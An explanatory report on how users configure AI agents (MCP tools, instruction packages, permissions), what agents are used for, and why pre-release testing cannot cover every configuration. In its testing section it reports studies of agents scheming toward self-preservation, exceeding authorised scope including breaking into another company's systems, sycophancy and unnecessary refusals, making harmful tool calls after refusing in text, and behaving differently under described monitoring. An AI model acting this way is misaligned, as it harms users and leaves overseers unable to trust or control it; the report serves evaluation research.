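# Evaluating and monitoring AI agents that users configure with their own prompts and tools

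## What does a user change when they configure an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as write text. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. Companies release agents as general products, and users configure them for particular tasks by writing instructions and choosing what the agent can access. For example, two customers might use the same model under the same product name, one to answer letters from tenants and the other to reconcile bank statements.

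An agent's configuration is everything that distinguishes it from other agents on the same model: its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory and tools and runs the agent's loop. Configuration matters for safety because the company that releases an agent can test only the configurations its staff have thought of. After release, customers create many of the systems that need to be evaluated (tested for what they can and will do) and monitored (watched while they work).

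### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. If a user asks it to deal with an overdue invoice, it tells them to find the invoice, check the due date and write to the supplier. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands, carrying out the steps while the model works from an incomplete picture of what is happening. With tools, a system that could only draft a letter can also send it (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

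The scaffold runs the model in a loop. It first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, for instance a mail search for messages from one supplier since 1 March. The scaffold picks out the call, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The next output may be a call to open an attached invoice, and the one after that a call to send a reply. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps. The full sequence of messages, calls and results on one task is the agent's trajectory.

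The model only writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out in the mailbox. The software can therefore also block the request, hold it for a person's approval or keep a copy.

Scaffolds vary considerably. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of AutoGPT, an early scaffold that gives the model a high-level goal and has it repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Chan and colleagues do not count a bare language model as an agent, but they say a scaffold makes it more of one. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, also treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with four components: how complex a goal the system can achieve, how complex an environment it can work in, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can proceed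 without human supervision. They count the use of several external tools as part of the complexity of the environment. On that definition, a user can make a system more agentic without changing the model, by connecting another tool or switching off a request for approval.

### How an MCP server offers its tools

Some tools are built into the product. Many others reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents. Stein calls it the dominant open protocol for this. The project behind it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but that figure doesn't measure the number of working agents.

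The host is the application the user has open, such as a chat assistant. It runs a separate client to handle the connection to each server. The server provides access to the mailbox, database or payment system, and Model Context Protocol documentation allows it to run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine belonging to the service. According to the protocol's architecture description, the design keeps the full conversation with the host and gives each server only the information it needs.

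When a user connects a server, the client can request its list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the server returns an entry for each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. For example, a mail server might return an entry named `search_mail`, with the description "Find messages by sender, date or words" and three input fields. The host gives these entries to the model. If the model then calls `search_mail`, the client forwards the name and arguments to the server, which runs the search and sends the result back the same way. If a call fails because, say, a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an error message that the host should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

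The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that once the user connects a server, the model's output determines which tool runs and when. The model chooses based on the conversation and the tool provider's descriptions. So connecting a server gives the agent text written by a third party as well as that party's functions.

A server's list of tools can change after the user connects it. The specification lets the server notify subscribed clients of a change, and they then fetch the new list. The list can also depend on the caller's credentials, so an employee with read-only rights might receive fewer tools than a manager. The specification does not allow the list to vary between connections for the same caller, or as a side effect of other requests. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) already included listing, calling and change notices. The July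 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the session, so every request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. It also gave tool lists a lifetime so that clients can reuse a stored copy. A client that relies on its stored copy and has not subscribed to notices may learn of a new tool only when the copy expires.

### What a user can set

Standing instructions are the most familiar setting. The company that serves the agent usually writes a system prompt, which the scaffold places before every conversation. The user adds their own instructions, such as which suppliers to treat as urgent, what tone to take and what never to do, and then gives the agent its goal for the day. The system prompt and the user's instructions can each be anywhere from one line to many pages long.

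Reusable instruction packages, which vendors often market as "skills", save a procedure so that users don't have to retype it. A package for closing the books at month's end might contain the steps, a report template and a small script for the arithmetic. The scaffold loads the package when the task comes up. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can supply something similar but more limited, which the MCP documentation calls "prompts". These are reusable templates that help structure an interaction with the model. A user can write a package or install someone else's, but an agent with an installed package may work from instructions that its user has never read.

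Memory carries information from one task to the next. Without it, an agent starts each conversation with only its instructions. Stein connects memory with the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a good memory system carries information from one such window to the next. For example, a research agent that records its progress can sustain work that a customer-service agent with no record of earlier exchanges cannot. Memory is unusual among the settings because the user switches it on but writes hardly any of its contents, which build up from the agent's own work.

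Permissions determine which accounts, folders and functions the agent can access with its credentials. Together, tools and permissions fix the agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. An agent can often reach the same resource in more than one way. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access the files in a person's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the person supplies the login, or through a tool that runs code if the person supplies the access token. Permissions also determine which calls run immediately and which wait for a human to confirm them. Stein attributes an agent's autonomy to this part of how someone has set up the system, not to its tools. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri stop for the user at most steps, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can complete many steps from a single prompt. Claude Code has a settings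 file for default permissions and a mode called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It leaves the form of user interaction to whoever builds the application, so whether a confirmation box appears depends on the application and its settings.

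Finally, users can set a schedule that starts the agent's loop at a fixed time or when something happens, such as a message arriving, without anyone typing a request. There may be nobody at the screen when a scheduled agent reaches a step that needs approval, so the user has to decide beforehand whether to grant permission or let the work wait.

Public inventories of agents describe products rather than each user's configuration. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) records the base model, planning method, memory, action space and user interface of 67 deployed systems, using public information and correspondence with developers. Two customers of one product can differ in nearly every setting above and still share a single entry.

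### Who decides what

Four parties shape what an agent does. The developer builds the model or the agent, and sets the model's general abilities and tendencies through training. The deployer runs the system and serves it to users. According to Shavit and colleagues, the deployer provides the system prompt and the interface, and routes the model's calls to tools. The user instructs the agent and sets its goal. The tool provider runs a service that the agent calls, and decides which functions to offer, how to describe them, and which requests to accept.

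One company may hold several of these roles or share a role with other companies. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI is the developer because it trained the model. It also shares the role of deployer with a second company. OpenAI serves the model and connects it to tools such as a code-running environment, while the second company builds the app, writes the system prompt and supplies an email template. The user is the customer who opens the app and enters their scheduling requirements.

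That division is clear as long as the customer only types requests. It becomes less clear once the customer connects tools, because Shavit and colleagues list choosing what the model's calls can reach as a deployer's task. Chan and colleagues describe two ways users come to take on this task. A deployer may serve a plain model that users combine with a scaffold such as AutoGPT, or it may offer a finished agent that users can extend, as OpenAI did when it let users build and share custom agents with browsing, coding and file-access tools. In both cases the user does part of the deployer's work, generally with less technical knowledge than the deployer but a better idea of what the work is for.

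Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked actions without explicit approval, the user could have declined to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can therefore blame the others. If the user controls the approval setting, the deployer has one more reason to blame the user.

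### A bookkeeper's four configurations

For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might subscribe to a general assistant and at first connect nothing to it. She writes standing instructions about the firm and its suppliers, asks questions, and copies the drafts she likes into her own mail program. The assistant is not yet strictly an agent because it has no tools.

Some weeks later she connects her mailbox and the firm's shared files. She switches on memory, installs a month-end package that a colleague recommended, and schedules a run for 7 a.m. each weekday. In each run, the agent goes through new mail, files the invoices and answers routine queries from suppliers. In the spring she adds a tool from the firm's payment provider and sets it to ask for her approval before each payment. Finally, she adds a web browser, because several suppliers publish their invoices only on their own websites,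 and gives the agent her logins for those sites.

| Configuration | What she adds | What the system can now do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconnected assistant | Standing instructions | Answer questions and draft text |
| Mail and files | Mailbox, shared files, memory, month-end package, weekday schedule | Search, read and send mail; open and edit shared files |
| Payments | Payments tool, with approval before each payment | Look up payees and make payments from the firm's account |
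| Browser | Web browser, with logins for supplier sites | Open web pages, click, fill in and submit forms |

Stein's classification of tools helps describe the steps. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general ones. Mail search is a perception tool, and sending mail is an action. The payments tool is a narrow action tool. The browser can read and act, and it is general because it works on any page that she or the agent can open.

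Throughout all this the developer has not altered the model, and the deployer has not altered the system prompt.

### The problem in the research literature

Users can customise an agent by prompting it or by connecting further tools. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a catalogue of unsolved technical questions in AI governance, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) write that this makes the agent's uses and possible dangers "particularly difficult to foresee", which they say motivates measures for tracking and monitoring what agents do. They make this claim in one sentence and support it with citations rather than data of their own.

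Shavit and colleagues define agentic systems partly by the fact that nobody has specified their behaviour in advance. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back or whether it may pass work to other agents, so a complete list of its tools would still not settle what it will do.

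Reuel and colleagues take the measures themselves from Chan and colleagues, who propose agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Chan and colleagues begin their case for monitoring agents in use by arguing that testing before release does not account for users and deployers who later retrain the model, connect it to outside services or build a scaffold around it. They add that even two instances of the same system may have different tools and behave differently under different prompts.

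The claim that a user's configuration is difficult to foresee is more plausible than the claim that it is impossible to foresee. A deployer that lets customers connect a payments tool knows that some will pay bills with it, and can test for that. The payment provider knows what its own functions do. But neither had seen the bookkeeper's particular combination of a borrowed month-end procedure, an early-morning schedule, access to the firm's account and a browser logged in to a dozen supplier sites, which she put together over several months for ordinary reasons.

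## What do people use these agents for?

People use AI agents mainly for software development, and increasingly for office work such as data analysis and writing. The evidence comes from outside researchers, who count the tools and instruction packages that people publish and download, and from the companies that serve agents, which analyse their own records and publish summaries. If a bookkeeper installs a payments tool from a public registry, a researcher can count the installation but can't tell whether she ever pays a bill with it. Her agent provider's records might include the payment, but few people outside the company can see them.

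### The tools people download

Stein, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, assembled 177,436 tools that people had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars and pages that were not servers left 19,388. A language model sorted their tools into perception, reasoning and action, and matched each tool to a task in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Fourteen machine-learning graduates each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model in 81% of cases on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and in 78% on the broad field of work.

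About half of the published tools only read data, and 36% could take actions. But the share of monthly downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer became popular. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

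Stein also estimated the stakes, using a survey in which American workers rated how much their decisions affected other people and their employer. Most action tools supported occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than expected for an occupation with such high stakes. Medical tools could process images but generally could not authorise a prescription.

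Stein's download figures count how often computers fetch a copy of a server, which can differ from how often agents call its tools. The figures come from two public registries of software packages and cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each day without the agent ever calling the tool, while someone who installs the server once and uses it for a year adds only one. Remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat applications need no download, so the bookkeeper might not appear in the figures.

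To turn server downloads into shares of tools, Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a mail server offers two tools for reading mail and two for sending and deleting it, one download adds two perception uses and two action uses, even if the agent only reads mail. On one of the two registries, 13 servers made up 79% of downloads, so misclassifying one popular server could noticeably shift the result. Stein also warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures are good evidence that the popular tools now let agents act, but much weaker evidence of how often agents do so.

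Agents also help write the tools. Stein looked for traces of AI assistance in each project's first month, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author or a settings file for a coding agent, and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. This method misses code pasted in from a chat window, so some of the increase may come from programmers switching from chat windows to agents that leave these traces. Still, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000 over the same period, and AI assistance makes it easier to produce more of them.

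### Watching for payment tools

Stein's count was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, in which the AI Security Institute worked with the Bank of England. The trial sorted servers into those that only displayed past payments, those that created payment requests, and those that could execute payments, either through a company such as PayPal or directly in cryptocurrency. The number that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

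This tool-level monitoring shows regulators what agents could do if people connected them to the tools, and roughly when interest is growing, but it gives no information about actual payments. Its main advantage is that it can pick up new uses early. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. Stein suggests using such counts as an early scan, so that regulators know which firms to interview and what usage data to request.

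The method works less well for general-purpose tools, which grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious use, but an agent can use a browser tool to pay a supplier, read a newspaper or change a password, and the server's description is the same in each case. Stein acknowledges that tool counts will become less informative if the trend continues.

### What agents do with their tools

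Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies tool calls instead of downloads. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software runs its Claude models. It used Claude to classify each call from the system prompt and the preceding conversation, then grouped similar calls so that its researchers did not have to read customers' data.

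Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Anthropic estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, but this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

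These percentages are a model's ratings. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. This can happen when an agent moderates messages, because the transcript contains the words of a person who isn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's employees may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

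The study also looks at each call on its own, because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. It therefore cannot tell whether several calls that seem harmless add up to something harmful. Reading a supplier's bank details, editing a spreadsheet and making a payment might each look routine, but together they could be fraud. Anthropic also cannot always distinguish real use from a test. Some of the riskiest groups of calls involved hidden code for stealing credentials, and Anthropic believes many of these were security evaluations. It could not confirm that the cryptocurrency trades in the sample took place.

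Anthropic also leaves out any group of calls that comes from too few customers. That protects privacy, but it removes unusual uses from the results, and those would be the hardest for a developer to foresee.

### Why 65% and 0.8% do not conflict

Action tools account for 65% of tool downloads, while only 0.8% of calls have irreversible effects. Both can be true because users can undo many of the changes that action tools make, and agents with action tools also make many calls that only read. The two studies also cover different populations, since Stein counted downloads of public servers and Anthropic sampled calls from its own customers.

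Suppose the bookkeeper's mail and file servers offer ten tools, six of which can change something. One morning, her agent searches the mailbox 40 times, opens 30 messages, files or edits 29 documents and sends one reply. Then 60% of its tools are action tools, but 30% of its calls are actions and 1% are irreversible.

The example also shows that the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how many tasks include an irreversible action. If the agent sends one reply every morning, every run includes one, even though 99% of its calls are reversible. Anthropic could not group API calls into tasks, so it could not calculate the share of tasks with an irreversible step. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long programming jobs with hundreds of file edits, which probably lowers the figure. Even at 0.8%, the sample included about 8,000 irreversible calls.

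### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic takes the two trends together to mean that beginners check each step beforehand, and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

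That interpretation is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic itself notes. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and may have trusted it more from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that both interruption rates are low, since even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. The turn data alone can't distinguish users who watched and saw nothing wrong from users who weren't watching.

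The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with the models' abilities. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

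The approval figures are already dated. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" by default from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check reviews each tool call so the user doesn't have to. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default on those plans the following week. Users who had chosen another default in Claude Code could keep it.

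The announcement also gives newer figures on what users did before the change. They approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic published these figures to argue for the new default, and a high approval rate could mean either careless clicking or mostly harmless requests. Still, many users had already removed part of the approval step themselves. Since August, automatic approval has also become a poorer measure of trust, because many users now get it without choosing it.

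### Use beyond programming

The share of agent use that is programming depends heavily on the product. Stein compares several sources using the same occupational categories. Computer and mathematical work made up 92% of tool downloads, 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and 52% of use on Anthropic's API. It made up only 30% of queries to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. These sources cover different months and count different things, and some of the traffic on OpenRouter and Anthropic's API does not come from agents. Even so, the gap between a browser agent and tools for programmers is large, and a deployer who assumed that its customers were programmers could be badly wrong.

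People are increasingly using coding agents for other work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A model classified the sessions, but Anthropic could check some of the labels against automatic records. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code, the records showed that code had changed.

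The same study estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do in a session but only 20% of those on how to do it, and that each prompt led to about ten actions on average. So even when users are present, they leave most of the individual steps to the agent. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably doesn't cover agents that run on a schedule while their users are asleep.

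*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, and compares personal accounts, business accounts and OpenAI's own employees. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and growth was faster among non-developers.

| Measure, around June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI employees |
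| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among users of Codex or ChatGPT | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used an instruction package during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

At OpenAI, employees also used Codex for recruiting, sales, planning and communication. They have unlimited use, plenty of training and colleagues who build the product, so they show what heavy use can look like rather than what is typical. Use in business accounts stayed closer to software, although sales, marketing and recruiting staff often used Codex to produce documents. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, some as paid contractors.

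Users also gave Codex larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of active personal users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced human eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated those times from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Because one large request in a month is enough to count, the measure also rises when people send more requests, so it probably overstates how much the typical request grew.

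### How much users configure

The figures on instruction packages are the most relevant to configuration. Johnston and colleagues found that, across all account types, the share of active Codex users who used at least one package in a week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Some packages come with the product, but the growth came especially from packages that users or their organisations had written and from plugins, which bundle packages with software and connections to outside tools. OpenAI can test the packages it distributes, but a package that a firm writes to prepare its monthly report may exist only within that firm.

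Stein suggested tracking published instruction packages, because they reveal more about the intended work than a general-purpose browser tool does. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) analysed a list of 3.8 million such package files from public GitHub projects, gathered in July 2026. About half could not be retrieved. The researchers removed duplicates, files with very short or non-English descriptions, and files that a language model judged unrelated to work, which left about 888,000. They measured how closely the wording of each description matched nearly 18,000 occupational tasks, and combined the results into a score for each occupation.

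Forecasts made before the current generation of AI had not ranked the occupations with the closest matches as the most open to automation. Among occupations that usually require at least a master's degree, the match weakened as pay rose. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have more freedom to decide when to write their procedures down, but their data cannot separate the two explanations.

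Someone who publishes a package thought the procedure worth writing and sharing, but that doesn't mean anyone runs it. The contributors are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and private packages are missing. The score only ranks occupations against each other, so it doesn't measure what proportion of accountants, for example, use an agent.

Outsiders can check very little of the evidence from companies. *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations but released only aggregate results, without the prompts, tool inputs or outputs. *AgentLogs* is a dataset of public logs from coding agents that run on GitHub's servers. An earlier public collection, SWE-chat, has nearly 18,000 conversations, and *AgentLogs* has about twenty times as many tasks. Other researchers can test a classification against individual tasks in these logs, but the logs cover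 only public programming projects, so they exclude agents that read someone's mail or pay their suppliers.

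## Why can testing before release not cover what users will build?

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before a company releases a model or agent. The argument that it cannot cover what users will build has four premises. Users can create far more configurations than anyone can test. A model's behavior varies with its configuration. Configurations, tools and their surroundings change after release. Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The first premise follows from the number of possible configurations, while the other three depend on evidence of varying strength.

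### Counting the configurations

Suppose an assistant offers 20 optional tools. A user can choose 190 different pairs of tools and 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sets in all, since each tool can be on or off. At one minute each, a tester would need about three hours to test the pairs and about two years to test all the sets. Even then, the tester would have tried each set on only one task, with the same instructions, memory and permissions every time.

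Instructions add many more possibilities. Reuel and colleagues consider texts of only 20 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. The early model GPT-2 used roughly 50,000 different tokens, which allow about 10^94 such texts, compared with an estimated 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Most of those texts are gibberish, so the figure overstates the problem, but real instructions are often much longer than 20 tokens. Whether an output is harmful can also depend on the context. The same payment might settle a real invoice or a forged one, so testers have to judge each result as well as produce it. In practice, evaluators search the areas they expect to be most dangerous.

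A large number of possible configurations doesn't by itself make testing inadequate. If each tool's effect on the agent didn't depend on what else the user had connected, testing 20 tools separately might be enough.

### The same model in different configurations

*History Anchors* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful steps and the model had to choose the next action. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action. When the researchers added one sentence asking the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, the same four models chose harmful actions in 91% to 98% of the scenarios.

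A history of three harmful steps is unusual, and choosing from a short list is simpler than real agent work. But the added sentence was an ordinary instruction. A user who liked last month's work might well ask an agent to carry on in the same way.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a less extreme change in tests of agents that operate phones. GPT-5.5 acted unsafely in 9% of about 200 cases under a strict prompt and 25.5% under a minimal one. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers changed the reference answers along with the prompt.

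In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's goals in 400 scenarios, mostly about software and files, in which the agent could complete its immediate task honestly. All five models they tested schemed, or covertly pursued misaligned goals, much more often when also given a long-term goal such as self-preservation. However, the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given both a goal and a hint. That selection probably exaggerates the effect of the goal, and the results don't show how common scheming is in ordinary use.

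Scaffolds can also affect a model's safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The study used 60,112 scored responses to compare direct answers with answers through three scaffolds. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, which divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the results, lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 answers.

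The average also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with map-reduce, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Someone who had tested only Llama 4 would have wrongly expected Opus to improve. This is partly because map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved most scores by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold, so some of the apparent change in safety is a change in what the test measures.

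Tools affect what a model refuses to do as well as what it can do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare models' refusals in chat with their behaviour when they could call tools. Models sometimes refused a request in text but still made the tool call. This happened with up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it.

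Longer work with tools may weaken refusals further. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process both images and text refused harmful requests less often with tools than without. The paper suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

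Configuration can also determine whether an agent succeeds. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores in two scaffolds. The first, a standard scaffold, let the model carry forward its own notes. The second preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the first scaffold and 98.6% in the second. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

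An evaluator who saw only the 17.5% could easily have concluded that the model lacked an ability it had. Reuel and colleagues therefore say that a behavioural test gives only a lower bound on a model's potential for harmful behaviour. A model that doesn't do something in a test may be unable to do it, or the test may have used the wrong prompt or scaffold.

### What changes after release

Improving a scaffold can make an existing model more capable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol first scored poorly on the benchmark's puzzle games. OpenAI then switched on two settings, one to retain the model's reasoning and the other to condense long conversations, and the model's scores tripled without any change to the model itself.

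Small differences in the surrounding software can also cause failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave coding agents a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component and the grader then crashed. Testers can find such a mismatch in their own laboratory, but they can't inspect every customer's computer.

New uses also appear after release. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who build on openly available models struggle to keep safety tools up to date with them. In one of its examples, medical staff increasingly used speech-to-text tools to transcribe consultations, and researchers later found invented material in the records, including treatments that had never taken place. The example shows how people can move a tool into a setting where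 its errors matter much more, though the paper describes developers' difficulties and does not measure how often old tests fail.

Developers can retest after changes they make themselves, such as Anthropic's change to the default approval mode in Claude Code. They are much less likely to know when a tool provider adds a function to its server or a user rewrites a standing instruction.

### When a model can recognise a test

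Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. This is a problem for testing only if the model also behaves differently as a result. In that case, more tests of the same kind would only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

Tests often don't resemble real work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two versions of one situation. In the test version, the model reads a short description saying that its developers will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. In the realistic version, an email about the new model arrives among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, and nobody asks a question. A model could respond differently to the two versions because the first looks like a test, or because the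 first states the moral choice explicitly.

Ruan and colleagues provide some evidence that telling models about monitoring can change their behaviour. They varied which parts of the agent's work the scenario described as monitored. In several proprietary models, describing only the agent's actions as monitored increased scheming, although the effects of oversight were mixed overall. The experiment doesn't show that models can recognise a test without being told, or that they behave better when they do. The case for this premise is therefore weaker than for the others, but the coverage argument doesn't depend on it.

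### What a test with no failures establishes

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound on p, set this probability to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

If no failures occur in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be high enough to cause about 1,000 failures in a million runs.

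| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 10 |

A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of runs. After its own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement on this test, but a 0% result from 100 runs could still occur with a true failure rate of 3%, and one from 3,000 runs with a rate of 0.1%.

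The runs must also be independent. If a tester runs 30 tasks 100 times each and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the 3,000 runs provide only 30 independent observations. The bound is then about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Real agents vary between runs, so the right figure would usually lie between the two.

Even with independent runs, the bound applies only to the kind of use that the tester sampled. If we treat the 100 scenarios in *History Anchors* as a random sample, no harmful choices under the neutral prompt would give an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of harmful choices. That bound could be correct for the neutral prompt even though the same models failed more than 90% of the time with one extra sentence.

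A rare configuration can also cause most of the failures. If agents fail 0.1% of the time in the 99% of use that resembles the tests, and half the time in the other 1%, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%, six times the bound from the tests. Getting the 0.1% bound separately for each of the 190 pairs of tools would take 570,000 runs, and getting it for every possible set of tools would take more than three billion.

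### Testing samples of similar configurations

Testers don't need to try every configuration if similar ones behave alike. They could divide configurations into classes, such as agents that read mail and agents that make payments, and test a sample from each. This works only if testers know which features make configurations similar and users build few that fall outside the classes.

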